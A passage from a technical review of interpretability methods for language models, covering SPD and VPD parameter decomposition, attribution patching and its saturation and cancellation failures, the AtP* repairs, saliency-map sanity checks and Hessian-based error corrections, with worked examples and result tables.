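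SPD recovered this circuit, using one subcomponent in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices and the second layer's query and key matrices. It used 11 in the second layer's value matrix, probably because that matrix has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. The decomposed network reproduced the original's output almost exactly. Its attention pattern was also very close to the original's in the second layer (KL divergence 0.002), but less so in the first (0.385). Training counted only the final prediction, so attention at positions that didn't affect it may have been free to vary.

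Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. The decomposition used 96 subcomponents. Two subcomponents in the first MLP were active only for parts of Bryant's name, and one was active only for "Woods". Removing the directions for one athlete from GPT-2 small's weights made the model much less likely to predict his sport, with little effect on its prediction for the other athlete. This is useful evidence because the test uses the original model, not the decomposed one.

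Most of the model is irrelevant to two sentences, so training on so few examples can make the spare subcomponents perform computations that the original model doesn't. Christensen and Smith countered this by masking a random subset of layers at each step, which prevents the decomposed layers from relying on one another. They also trained the network to reproduce the output when every mask was exactly *g*. Bushnaq and colleagues later warned in the VPD paper that setting every mask to *g* in training makes it easy to reconstruct the output well from the important subcomponents without capturing more of the model's computation.

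Christensen and Smith call their evaluation qualitative and task-specific, and leave open whether the method works on larger models. They worked separately from SPD's developers but discussed the research with them and contributed to SPD's development, so their test is only partly independent.

### What VPD adds

VPD appeared in April 2026 in a technical report from the interpretability company Goodfire and the research programme MATS. Its most important addition is an adversary that searches for harmful masks. Bushnaq and colleagues had found that decompositions trained only with random masks could fail badly under masks chosen to do damage.

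Random draws can miss even simple redundancy. If either of two parts is enough, as in *y* = min(1, *mₐ* + *mᵦ*), and both have *g* = 0, half of all random draws lower the output. With ten such parts, the output falls only when their masks add up to less than 1, which happens about once in 3.6 million draws. Such a draw would almost never occur during training.

The adversary uses projected gradient ascent. It calculates how the output error would change with each *r*, moves every *r* in the direction that increases the error, and sets any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. In the example *y* = 5 + *mₐ* − *mᵦ*, the correct output is 5 and both parts wrongly have *g* = 0. The table shows the search from masks of 0.6 and 0.5, with a step size of 1 and squared error as the loss.

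| Step | *mₐ* | *mᵦ* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The adversary finds the most harmful combination, which strongly pushes training to raise the two scores. Searching from scratch at every training step would be slow, so VPD keeps the values of *r* from one batch to the next and updates them three times per step. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this shortcut isn't principled, because training could trap the adversary where it no longer finds the worst masks. When they evaluate the decomposition, they therefore start a new search for each batch and use more steps. VPD also keeps the random masks, which prevent training from stalling early and from optimising for the worst removals at the expense of ordinary ones.

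SPD only penalises the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. VPD keeps a penalty on the size of this difference, but also treats the leftover part of each matrix as an additional component with *g* fixed at 0, so both the random masks and the adversary can remove any amount of it. The subcomponents and the leftovers then add up exactly to the original weights, and training discourages the leftovers from containing anything the model needs.

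The new frequency penalty addresses subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. Such a subcomponent costs no more under the ordinary penalty than two separate ones, because the total number of times that something is important stays the same. VPD adds a term that grows faster than the frequency:

frequency penalty = (1/*N*) × Σ *s* log₂(1 + *s*)

*N* is the number of positions in the batch, and *s* is the sum of *g*ᵖ over those positions for one subcomponent. Suppose a subcomponent has *g* = 1 at eight positions, four for each of two jobs. Then *s* is 8, and the subcomponent adds 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4, to the sum in the penalty. Two subcomponents with four positions each would together add only 18.6, so splitting it lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the logarithm, but chose the formula largely because it worked.

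The frequency penalty makes the estimate differ slightly from the definition. A subcomponent's ablatability on one input depends only on that input, but the penalty pushes the score down harder if the subcomponent is often important on other inputs. When effects are small, a common mechanism could therefore score lower than a rare one that contributes just as much.

VPD also replaces the many small predictors with a single transformer. It receives the inputs to all 24 decomposed weight matrices, 27,648 numbers per position, and returns all 38,912 scores. It can use later positions as well as earlier ones, which makes sense because a computation at one word may matter only for a prediction several words later.

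The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that the predictor has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses. The model was trained on about 52 billion tokens and the decomposition on about 13 billion. Since compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, training the predictor alone took about twice as much compute as training the model. After that, scoring every component on a new text takes only one run of the model and one of the predictor, whereas patching would need a separate run for each component.

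Cutting off *g* at 0 can leave a subcomponent stuck there, because small adjustments to the predictor no longer affect the score. SPD avoided this by letting the masks fall slightly below zero, which its definition doesn't permit. VPD also makes a smaller change to SPD: it alters only the training signal and doesn't let the masks fall below zero. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this largely stopped a high penalty from splitting one component into too many pieces, as it did in SPD. At least some of SPD's sensitivity to *β*₃ therefore came from an implementation detail.

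VPD still needs careful tuning. The VPD paper lists six settings that usually have to change for a new model, and says the importance penalty's weight and the two learning rates need the most tuning. The SPD paper described the penalty weight as far less sensitive than *k*. That may be true, but the weight is still one of the most sensitive settings in VPD.

### Results on a small language model

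The main test of VPD used the 67-million-parameter language model introduced at the start of the report. After training, 9,972 subcomponents were still in use, meaning their average *g* was above one in a million. An average of 205 had a *g* above zero at each position, with 92 in the last of the four layers and 19 in the second.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much of the model these subcomponents capture by running it with different sets of weights and measuring the cross-entropy on text. They also converted each result into a share of the original model's training. A share of 10% means that the decomposed model predicts text as well as the original did after 10% of its training. Every row except the original model leaves out the leftover weights.

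| Weights in use | Cross-entropy | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, intact | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All subcomponents, with random masks from *g* to 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with *g* above 0, intact | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with *g* above 0.1, intact | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All subcomponents, each multiplied by *g* | 2.99 | 9.4% |
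| Only subcomponents with *g* above 0.5, intact | 3.02 | 8.0% |

So about 2% of the subcomponents in use are enough to predict text fairly well at each position. A cross-entropy of 2.94 means the correct token typically gets a probability of about one in nineteen, compared with one in fifteen in the original model. But this drop in performance is substantial when measured in training compute, because the last small improvements in a language model take most of the compute.

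If the scores met the definition exactly, every row except the two with cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.5 would have a cross-entropy of 2.71. Those two rows drop some subcomponents with a *g* above 0, which can raise the cross-entropy, but removing subcomponents with *g* = 0 should not. But removing them completely gives a higher cross-entropy than masking them at random, which leaves half of each one in place on average. The subcomponents with *g* = 0 therefore contribute something together, even if each contributes very little.

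Cross-entropy also understates how much the predictions change. Random masks on random subsets of the matrices gave a KL divergence of 0.24 from the original model, while the table shows that cross-entropy rose by only 0.13 under random masks. Evidently, some of the changes don't make the predictions worse on real text. Masks chosen by an adversary change the output much more than random masks do.

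Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which replace a model's MLP layers with new functions trained to give similar outputs from a small number of active features. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the increase in cross-entropy. For the same number of active parts, VPD did better than two kinds of transcoder under all three ways of counting the parts. But the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because VPD is trained on the model's final output while transcoders are normally trained on each layer's output. When the methods had matching objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, though it did better when the test differed from the training.

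The share of training is harder to compare with other research because few researchers report it. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result of 10% for GPT-4 with one layer's activations replaced by a sparse approximation. VPD's 8 to 27% covers all the layers of a far smaller model, and the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well. VPD's result doesn't show that the method would work on a model of GPT-4's size. VPD's developers expect that larger models will need a larger predictor, and that deeper ones may need more steps from the adversary.

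### Where gradients remain

SPD and VPD no longer use gradients to score components, as attribution does, but they still use them to train the predictor. If a gradient leads to the wrong adjustment to *g*, later training steps still apply new masks, run the network and measure the actual error. Gradients affect how quickly training finds good scores and whether it finds them at all.

The adversary depends on gradients more heavily, because they determine which combinations of removals it tries. In the example of *y* = min(1, *mₐ* + *mᵦ*), suppose the search starts with both masks at 0.9. Small changes to the masks leave the output at 1, so every slope is zero and the adversary doesn't move. It would miss the damage from removing both parts, although a search that started with both masks at 0.4 would find it immediately. The flat regions that make gradient attribution misleading can therefore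 also cause the adversary to miss failures. So although a harmful mask proves that a set of scores is wrong, the scores may still be wrong if the search doesn't find one.

Bushnaq and colleagues use gradient attribution again to study how subcomponents work together. They draw attribution graphs, in which the nodes are subcomponents and the edges show how strongly one influences another. They score the edges with gradients, so the slope is again the measurement, as in edge attribution patching. Ablation during training tests whether the network can do without a subcomponent, but not whether the edge scores are accurate. A graph can therefore contain the right subcomponents and still misrepresent the connections between them, especially where an influence passes through a saturated softmax.

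## Why gradients miss components that matter

Attribution patching can give a component a score near zero even though patching it changes the output. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes. One is saturation, where a component feeds into a function that is flat at the component's clean value, so the slope there doesn't predict the effect of a large change. The other is cancellation, where a component affects the output by several routes that nearly offset each other, so a small error in the estimate for one route can bring the estimated total close to zero.

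Both causes produce false negatives, and a researcher who patches only the top-ranked components will never find them. These errors are purely numerical, because patching a missed component would reveal its effect.

### Saturated attention

Suppose a researcher replaces the key at one position and leaves everything else alone. The weight that a query gives to that position is then a sigmoid function of *z*, which is the score between the query and the key, shifted by an amount that depends on the other positions' scores:

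sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. At *z* = 8 its value is 0.9997 and its slope is about 0.0003. If patching lowers *z* to −2, the first-order estimate of the change is this slope times −10, a fall of about 0.003. The true fall is about 0.88, because the sigmoid is 0.12 at *z* = −2.

| Change in *z* | Slope at the start | Estimated change in weight | True change in weight |
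|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to −2 | 0.0003 | −0.003 | −0.88 |
| −8 to 2 | 0.0003 | +0.003 | +0.88 |
| −2 to 8 | 0.105 | +1.05 | +0.88 |
| 0 to −8 | 0.25 | −2.00 | −0.50 |

The estimate is fairly accurate for the reverse of the original change, from −2 to 8. Whether attribution patching misses a key can therefore depend on which prompt the researcher treats as clean. For a change from 0 to −8, the estimate is four times too large, but patching the component would correct that.

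Kramár and colleagues looked for this problem in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. They ranked its attention components by true patching effect and by estimated effect. Many queries and keys ranked far too low in the estimates. For many of these, replacing the query or key greatly changed where the head attended, as saturation would predict.

Neurons also have flat regions, but researchers can avoid them by treating the neuron's activation as the component, instead of the input to its nonlinear function. This doesn't change the result of real patching, but it improves the gradient estimate because the gradient no longer passes through the neuron's own flat region. The flat region matters again when researchers score connections into a neuron, so Kramár and colleagues propose recomputing the neuron's activation.

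### Recomputing the softmax

The repair for attention, which Kramár and colleagues call the QK fix (for queries and keys), runs the softmax again with the replacement in place and uses gradients only for what comes afterwards. For a query, the estimate is:

estimated effect = Σⱼ (patched weight of position *j* − clean weight of position *j*) × (slope of *L* with respect to that weight)

The patched weights come from combining the query from the reference prompt with the keys from the clean prompt. Doing this for every query takes about as much compute as the attention part of one forward pass.

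Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.9997 and another position the rest, and patching the query cuts the first weight to 0.12. Suppose too that the logit difference rises by 2 per unit of weight on the first position and doesn't depend on the second weight. The repaired estimate of the change in logit difference is −0.88 × 2 = −1.76 logits, while plain attribution patching would give −0.007.

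Keys take more work, because every query from the same position onwards uses them. With *T* tokens, the obvious method replaces each of the *T* keys and recomputes up to *T* weights for up to *T* queries, so its cost grows with *T*³. Kramár and colleagues found a shortcut. Changing one score changes the weight of that position, but the other weights stay in the same proportions to one another. If *w* is the clean weight and Δ*s* is the change in the score, then:

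patched weight = sigmoid( log(*w*/(1 − *w*)) + Δ*s* )

The other weights all scale by the same factor, so the total remains 1. This reduces the growth in compute to *T*², and the correction for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

A head's output is exactly linear in its attention weights when its values are fixed, so the repaired estimate is accurate up to the head's output. The estimate still linearises the later layers, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* traces most of the error in attribution patching to those layers.

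### Effects that cancel

A head can raise an answer's logit directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and lower it indirectly, through its effect on a later neuron. Suppose patching a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95, for a total of 0.05. The gradient estimate of the direct effect is often good, but the estimate of the indirect effect tends to be less reliable because that effect passes through more nonlinear functions.

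| Error in the indirect effect | Direct | Indirect | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5% too large | 1.00 | −0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 5% too small | 1.00 | −0.9025 | 0.0975 |
| 10% too large | 1.00 | −1.045 | −0.045 |

An error of 5% makes the component look twenty times less important than it is. An error of 10% in the same direction does much less harm, because the resulting estimate of −0.045 is almost the right size and the ranking ignores the sign. The ranking misses the component only if the error nearly cancels the net effect. This is unlikely for any one component, but a large model has so many that it will happen to some of them.

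Here a single component has two effects, whereas in the earlier example of 5 + *a* − *b* the effects of two components cancelled. If this component's effects cancelled exactly, patching would also measure zero, and attribution patching would match the result it is meant to approximate.

The second repair, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time. Blocking a layer means setting to zero the gradient that flows back through its attention heads and MLP, while the residual stream still carries gradients past it. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value. In a network with *L* layers, GradDrop makes one estimate for each blocked layer and combines them:

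score = average over prompt pairs of [ 1/(*L* − 1) × Σ |estimate with one layer blocked| ]

The sum covers all *L* layers, but blocking the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero, so the formula divides by *L* − 1.

Suppose the component with an estimated total of 0.0025 is in a 12-layer network, and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00, while blocking any of the other ten later layers leaves the estimate at 0.0025. The score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.0025)/11, or about 0.093, which is 37 times the original estimate. This is nearly twice the true effect, but the purpose of the score is to rank the component highly enough for someone to patch it. The score would be the same if the indirect effect were spread evenly over ten later layers. The benefit is smaller in a deeper network: with 36 layers and one layer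 carrying the indirect effect, the score would be 0.031.

GradDrop needs *L* extra backward passes but no extra forward passes, and reusing intermediate results reduces the number to (*L* + 1)/2. For 36 layers this is 18.5 backward passes, which take about as much compute as 37 forward passes.

A repair like this could create new false negatives if it lowered the scores of other components. Kramár and colleagues show that it can't lower them much: if only *K* later layers in an *L*-layer network influence a component's estimate, the new score is at least (*L* − *K* − 1)/(*L* − 1) of the old one. With 36 layers, five of which influence the estimate, the score keeps at least 86% of its value. The repair could also inflate scores and create false positives, but only where there is a lot of cancellation.

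Dividing each component's direct effect by its total effect tests whether cancellation caused the false negatives. A high ratio means that indirect effects offset much of the direct one. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit well with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so two indirect routes would have to cancel each other.

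GradDrop also slightly changes what the score measures. When later components compensate for a patched head, patching measures a small effect. Blocking the compensating layer removes the compensation from the estimate and raises the head's score. Kramár and colleagues suggest that this may partly offset patching's tendency to miss such heads, but a researcher who then checks the head by patching it alone loses the benefit.

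### Normalisation of the residual stream

LayerNorm can also cause gradients to miss large effects, mainly when a researcher patches the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If the clean vector is (1, 0) and the reference vector is (0, 1), patching changes the output from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The first-order estimate of the new output is (1, 1). It includes the effect of adding the reference vector but misses the effect of removing the clean one, because slightly shortening a vector doesn't change the output when the model divides by length. If the metric were the first number in the output, the true effect would be −1 and the estimate would be 0.

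Nanda suggested treating the length as a constant in the backward pass, which gives the exact answer here. In the toy model, this generally helps when the clean and reference vectors are more than 60 degrees apart and often hurts when they are closer. AtP\* doesn't treat the length as a constant, because patching one head or neuron usually changes the residual stream only a little.

### How well AtP and AtP\* find important components

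AtP\* is attribution patching with the QK fix and GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues tested it on four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They scored either every neuron or every attention head's query, key, value and output, at every token position. The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token on the clean prompt.

| Prompts | Clean prompt | Reference prompt |
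|---|---|---|
| Cities, one pair | Names Barcelona and asks for its country | Names Beijing instead |
| Names, one pair | Michael and Jessica go to a bar, and Michael gives a drink to someone | Ashley gives the drink |
| Random text, one pair | A passage from a large text dataset | An unrelated passage |
| Names, 120 pairs | Two of six names in a fixed template | A third name gives the object |
| "A" or "an", 100 pairs | Names an object such as "boat", then stops where "a" should come next | Names an object such as "apple", then stops where "an" should come next |

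Each method was scored by the number of forward passes it needed to find the *K* components with the largest true effects, counting both the passes for the initial estimates and those for patching candidates in order. A perfect ranking would need exactly *K* passes. The test is sensitive to false negatives because if a method ranks even one important component far down the list, the researcher has to patch everything above it first.

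The simplest alternative patches components in random order. For sets of prompts, Kramár and colleagues improved it by first testing each component on a few pairs and then concentrating on the promising ones. Three other methods patch many components at once and assume that their effects roughly add up. The blocks method divides the components into fixed groups, patches each group as a whole, and then patches individual components in the groups with the largest effects. The hierarchical method does the same with groups inside larger groups, each split three ways. Subsampling overwrites a random 1% or 3% of all components, repeats this many times, and scores each component by:

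average effect when the component was overwritten − average effect when it was not

These alternatives were more efficient than brute-force patching, but attribution patching was clearly more efficient than all of them, and AtP\* found the important components with even less compute. This held for all four model sizes. The size of the advantage depends on *K*, the prompts and the kind of component, so Kramár and colleagues plot the compute required for every *K* instead of quoting one ratio.

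On the cities pair, most of the improvement for attention components came from the QK fix. GradDrop found a few neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked very low, but its extra backward passes add compute to every search. AtP\* therefore scored worse than attribution patching with the QK fix alone on a summary measure that weights small and large *K* equally. When Kramár and colleagues required the methods to find only 90% of the top components instead of all of them, they saw that the false negatives left by AtP\* were a small minority.

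Attribution patching and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective on random text, even though neither prompt in a pair isolates one behaviour and the replacements are less targeted. On the sets of 100 and 120 pairs, GradDrop helped less, because a component whose effects cancel on one pair is usually detected on others, but the QK fix still helped.

AtP\* did noticeably worse when Kramár and colleagues measured the true effects on the name task by denoising instead of noising, and this remains unexplained. The choice of metric made little difference in the noising tests.

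The study measures how well the methods rank components, not how close the estimated effects are to the true ones. It covers one family of models and a handful of prompts, because finding the true effects takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues also observed a neuron that responds to one particular name. Because the true effects are averages over prompt pairs, such a neuron can count as unimportant even if its effect on that name is large.

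### Bounding what the search missed

After patching the top candidates, a researcher still doesn't know whether an important component lies further down the list. AtP\* doesn't guarantee that none was missed, so Kramár and colleagues developed a diagnostic that uses subsampling to put an upper bound on the size of a missed effect. Each random run overwrites many components together and so provides evidence about all of them.

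For each component outside the top *K*, the diagnostic uses the random runs to test the hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least some threshold *θ*. Suppose the output changes by 0.31 on average in runs that overwrite a component and by 0.30 in runs that don't. The estimated effect is 0.01. If its standard error is also 0.01, an effect of 0.033 or more would be at least 2.3 standard errors above the estimate, so the researcher can rule it out with about 99% confidence. The overall bound is the largest such threshold for any component outside the top *K*. More random runs shrink the standard errors and lower the bound.

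Kramár and colleagues tried this diagnostic on Pythia-12B after setting aside the 1,024 components that AtP\* ranked highest. On one prompt pair, one of the remaining components had a sizeable effect, and the bound fell to about the size of that effect reasonably early. On one of the larger sets of prompts, no large false negative remained, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. For a set of prompts, the diagnostic needs much less compute than the patching check, because each random run can use a different pair, while the patching check has to cover every pair for every candidate.

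The statistics assume that the average effects are roughly normally distributed, which Kramár and colleagues checked only by inspection. The diagnostic also assumes that effects add up. If components interact in pairs, the expected error in a component's score is the share of components overwritten in each run multiplied by the sum of that component's interactions with the others. In the example with *a* = *b* = 1, patching either part alone has no effect and patching both lowers *y* by 1, so the interaction is −1. With 1% of components overwritten in each run, *a* would get a score of −0.01. The diagnostic could then correctly show that patching *a* alone has almost no effect, but that would not be evidence that the network can do without both parts.

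### When Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching

*AtP\** documents failures of gradient attribution but still recommends attribution patching as the best of the screening methods it tested. Kramár and colleagues suggest AtP\* for a single prompt pair, attribution patching with the QK fix for attention components on a set of prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons on a set of prompts.

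They are less confident about whole layers, where replacements are larger and less linear. There are also few enough layers to patch directly. If that is still too slow, they recommend the blocks method for one prompt pair and subsampling for many. They say a researcher who needs to be confident that nothing is missing should run the diagnostic, while one who can tolerate both kinds of error may even skip the patching.

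### SPD's case against attributions

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argue against the kind of scores that APD used. They cite Syed and colleagues for the claim that gradient attributions often approximate causal importance poorly, and a 2018 study of image classifiers for the claim that attribution methods sometimes fail basic sanity checks.

Syed and colleagues do provide evidence of poor approximation. Besides the weak correlation on the documentation task, they found that the estimated effects were about twice as large as the measured ones. For the edges with the worst errors, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the edge moved from its clean value to its reference value, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect. But this evidence comes from one task in one small model, which is weak support for "often". It mainly concerns overestimates, which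 patching can correct, and Syed and colleagues still found that their gradient scores recovered known circuits better than ACDC on average. They also judged accuracy by the effect of patching a single edge, which the SPD paper does not accept as the definition of importance.

The other source is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map scores each pixel of an input image by its relevance to the classifier's decision. Researchers had often judged these maps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned, since a map that looks the same for an untrained network can't explain a trained one.

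"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports two tests. One was to replace a network's trained weights with random values, either cumulatively from the last layer backwards or in one layer at a time, and compare the saliency maps before and after. The other was to train a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

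| Method | How it scores pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score | Passed |
| GradCAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Slope multiplied by pixel value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope from a baseline, multiplied by the change | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Slope, but discarding negative values on the way back | Failed |
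| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |

Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomised. For a network trained on X-rays of hands, its maps for the trained and randomised versions were practically indistinguishable. Some of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a trained model.

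The results are mixed because each score is a pixel's value multiplied by a slope, so a pixel with value 0 scores 0 whatever the slope. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. Random slopes of 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.2 give scores of 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.2. Another set of random slopes might give 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.9. Both maps highlight the last two pixels. In the experiments, the signs of the scores soon lost any relation to the original signs once the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird or digit stayed visible.

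These results don't transfer easily to components inside a network. The plain gradient passed, and the methods that clearly failed alter or combine gradients in ways that APD and attribution patching don't. APD's score resembles gradient × input because it multiplies slopes by weights. But randomising a network changes its weights and leaves the pixel values the same, so the main reason for the mixed results doesn't apply to APD. A component with large weights might still get a high score regardless of its slopes, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test this.

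Passing the tests doesn't show that a score is accurate either. The tests detect whether the score depends on the trained network. A gradient at a saturated softmax does depend on it, but misses nearly the whole effect of a replacement. Adebayo and colleagues describe their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes even the failures, arguing that the results of the weight test depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and networks trained to identify only one of them, so the correct map should highlight that object. On these pictures, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed because their maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

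The failures Kramár and colleagues documented support the SPD paper's concern better than either source it cites, because they involve the internal components of language models and include important components that gradients score near zero. They are a good reason to expect similar errors in transformers, though they can't explain APD's mistakes on toy networks without attention, which had no softmax that could saturate. Such failures would also harm APD more than a search for components, because APD had no later patching step to correct its scores.

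## How large gradient errors are and what it costs to correct them

Kramár and colleagues tested only how well attribution patching ranks components. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang measured how far the method's estimates are from the true effects in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and proposed a correction.

### Curvature along the patch

A first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from the clean activation to its replacement. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. If *M* is the output metric as a function of one component's activation *a*, and patching changes *a* by δ, then:

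*M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*) = slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ² + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so its error is the sum of the other two. When the activation is a vector, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, *H*, and the middle term becomes ½ δᵀ*H*δ. The remainder depends on how quickly the curvature changes between the original and patched activations. It shrinks with the cube of δ's length, so it matters least for small patches.

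Suppose *M*(*a*) = *a* − *a*²/2 and a patch changes *a* from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 1, but the true effect is *M*(1) − *M*(0) = 0.5. The curvature is −1 everywhere, so the middle term is −0.5 and the remainder is zero. Adding the middle term to the estimate therefore gives the true effect exactly.

Zhang and Wang use the same term to judge whether an estimate is trustworthy:

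reliability score = |½ δᵀ*H*δ| / |first-order estimate|

The score in this example is 0.5. Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. At a score of 1, the omitted term is as large as the estimate and could cancel or double it. The formula divides by the estimate because finding the true effect would require patching.

The score is less useful for tiny effects because it divides by the estimate. A component with an estimate of 0.001 and an omitted term of 0.002 scores 2. One with an estimate of 1 and an omitted term of 0.5 scores only 0.5, even though its omitted term is 250 times as large. For estimates near zero, Zhang and Wang recommend looking at the absolute size of the possible error instead.

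### Why repairs close to the component fall short

When the component is the input to a neuron's nonlinear function, estimating the curvature takes the least computation if you use only that function's second derivative. Zhang and Wang found that this barely predicts the actual error, most of which comes from how later layers respond to the patch. Across three models, the curvature of the whole path from the neuron to the output was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the gradient estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, much worse than leaving them uncorrected.

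They argue that this is why AtP\* and similar repairs are incomplete. The argument fits the QK fix, which recomputes one softmax exactly and treats everything after it as linear. It fits GradDrop less well, because GradDrop changes how gradients pass through all the later layers.

Their paper describes AtP\*'s QK fix as linearising the softmax, but the original method recomputes it, so their test may not have used the method that Kramár and colleagues proposed. In Pythia-410M, their version of AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while their own correction reduced it to 1.0%.

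### The Hessian-vector correction

For an activation of 768 numbers, the Hessian has 589,824 entries, but the correction needs only the change in slope in the direction of the patch. One computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and then computes the gradient of the result. This gives the Hessian-vector product *H*δ, whose dot product with δ is the missing term. The procedure takes one forward pass and two backward passes. In Zhang and Wang's timings, it took almost three times as long as plain attribution patching.

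The multi-step version divides the patch into *K* equal steps, recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the estimated changes. Using *K* steps divides the bound on the remainder by *K*², so five steps reduce it by a factor of 25.

The saturated attention weight discussed earlier, sigmoid(*z*), illustrates what can go wrong with a single step.

| Change in *z* | True change | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Reliability score |
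|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.003 | −0.02 | −0.95 | 5.0 |
| −2 to 8 | +0.88 | +1.05 | +5.05 | +0.92 | 3.8 |

At *z* = 8 the curve is so flat that its slope and curvature are both tiny, so the one-step correction still misses nearly the whole effect. In the other direction, the plain estimate is fairly good, but the correction makes it much worse because it assumes the curve keeps bending upwards over the whole distance. Using five steps works well in both directions. The score is high in both rows, which is a correct warning for the first estimate but a false alarm for the second.

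### Measured errors

Zhang and Wang patched attention heads one at a time to obtain the true effects. Their main measure, the top-5 relative error, is the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects across all heads. If the true effects run from −1 to 3 and the five estimates are off by 0.72 on average, the error is 18%.

The table also includes integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time with ten steps, and GIM, a method described below.

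| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name task | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% | 54.71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name task | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run | 30.56% |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% | 34.07% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% | 77.68% |

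Plain attribution patching has substantial errors for the heads that matter most. Five steps remove over 80% of the error in GPT-2 and Llama on the name task, but help much less on factual recall, where Llama's error fell only from 53.19% to 48.69%. For Pythia-410M on the name task, the patch is too large for one step, as in the second row of the sigmoid table, and the correction more than doubles the error.

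According to the paper's text, the one-step correction reduces top-5 error by 72 to 90%, which doesn't agree with this table. In GPT-2, for instance, the reduction was about a third. The larger figures match the reduction in median error over all heads, which fell from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example. So attribution patching is quite accurate for a typical head but much less accurate for the most important ones.

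The size of the error also depends on the choice of component. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35.2% when they patched the inputs to neurons' nonlinear functions and 4.3% when they patched the outputs. This supports the advice of Kramár and colleagues to treat a neuron's activation as the component.

With enough steps, the multi-step correction and integrated gradients for a single head should both converge to the patching effect. But on the name task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35, so curvature is unlikely to explain the remaining error. The metric may change abruptly somewhere along the path, or the estimates may be converging to a slightly different quantity from the one Zhang and Wang measured by patching.

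### Rankings and one misplaced head

An estimate can be far off without changing the order of the components. Zhang and Wang compared the rankings from attribution patching and real patching using Kendall's tau, the share of component pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.35 on the name task in Pythia-410M to 0.72 on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, so the methods agreed on about two-thirds of the pairs in the first case and 86% in the second. The rankings agreed most closely in Gemma, even though its top-5 error was above 50%.

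The one-step correction barely changed these correlations. On the name task in GPT-2, tau went from 0.568 to 0.567. But a small change in the overall ranking can move an important head across the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit.

Attribution patching underestimates the effect of head L4H11 in GPT-2, for example, which detects repeated tokens. The head's true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. A researcher who patched only the top 20 candidates would miss it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 clearly indicates that the uncorrected estimate is unreliable.

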